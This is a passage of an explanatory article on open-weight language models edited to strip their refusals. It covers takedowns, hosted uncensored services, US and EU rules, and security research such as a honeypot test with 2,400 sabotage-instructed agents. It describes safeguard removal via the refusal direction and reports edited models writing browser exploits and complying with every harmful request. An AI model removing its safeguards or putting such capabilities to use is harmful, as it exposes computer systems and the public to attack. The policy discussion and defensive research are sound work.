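Taking down modified models can still help. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished models to everyone. Takedowns therefore matter most for people who would not or could not remove the safeguards on their own. The case for stricter hosting rules depends heavily on how many would-be attackers fit that description, which is unknown.

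### Commercial hosting and the law

Some companies sell access to edited models instead of publishing them. At the end of August 2026, a start-up launched a hosted version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals for security testers, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026). The company says the service still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. A host can keep such limits because customers never receive the weights. It could also check who its customers are or watch for misuse, but these measures are mostly up to the host.

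Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The US government had introduced a voluntary framework in August under which the main developers submit new models for safety checks before release, but 商傳媒 notes that it does not cover open models. No federal policy at that time required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, so making refusals hard to remove was voluntary.

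Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST gives hosting platforms a role in monitoring and reducing misuse, as Muhamed and colleagues mention, but it is not binding. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally counts as its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a direction uses almost no computing power, so by that measure people who edit models this way would usually not have these duties. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses an edited model to break into a computer.

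### Who needs a model that doesn't refuse?

Security research gives the clearest case for access to edited models. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) tested a honeypot, a fake industrial control system that attracts attackers so that defenders can learn about them. The researchers instructed 2,400 AI agents, all running on an edited 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to sabotage the equipment. A model that refuses to attack a plant would have been useless for this test. No real plant was involved, and the result could help defenders recognise such agents. The researchers list their use of a single compliant model as a limitation, since real attackers may use others.

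Guézennec also uses edited models in training courses, asking an ordinary model and an uncensored one the same question to show what alignment changes. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, the developer of one tool for removing refusals says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The developer has a stake in the answer, and the download counts can't confirm the claim because they don't show what people do with the models.

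The case for restriction has become stronger as open-weight models have improved. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions were removed. Removing them eliminated an obstacle to using skills the model already had. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks of such models outweigh the benefits, and points out that publishers lose control of a model once they release it.

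The two sides disagree more about how people should get access than about who should get it. A security tester could use a hosted model open only to vetted customers. That would not suit researchers who study how refusal works, because they need the weights. But they can usually remove refusals themselves, so they depend more on open weights than on thousands of ready-made uploads. Ready-made models do have one advantage for research, because another group can download exactly the same model and repeat the experiment.

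Andrew Arditi, whose work with colleagues on the refusal direction led to these edits, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. He would like a middle way between models that developers fully control and models with nearly every restriction removed, so that researchers could study how to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Platforms have so far made little use of the options in between. Users must accept conditions before downloading one of the edited GLM-5.3 models on Hugging Face, but this is a much weaker check than requiring them to show who they are and what they need the model for.
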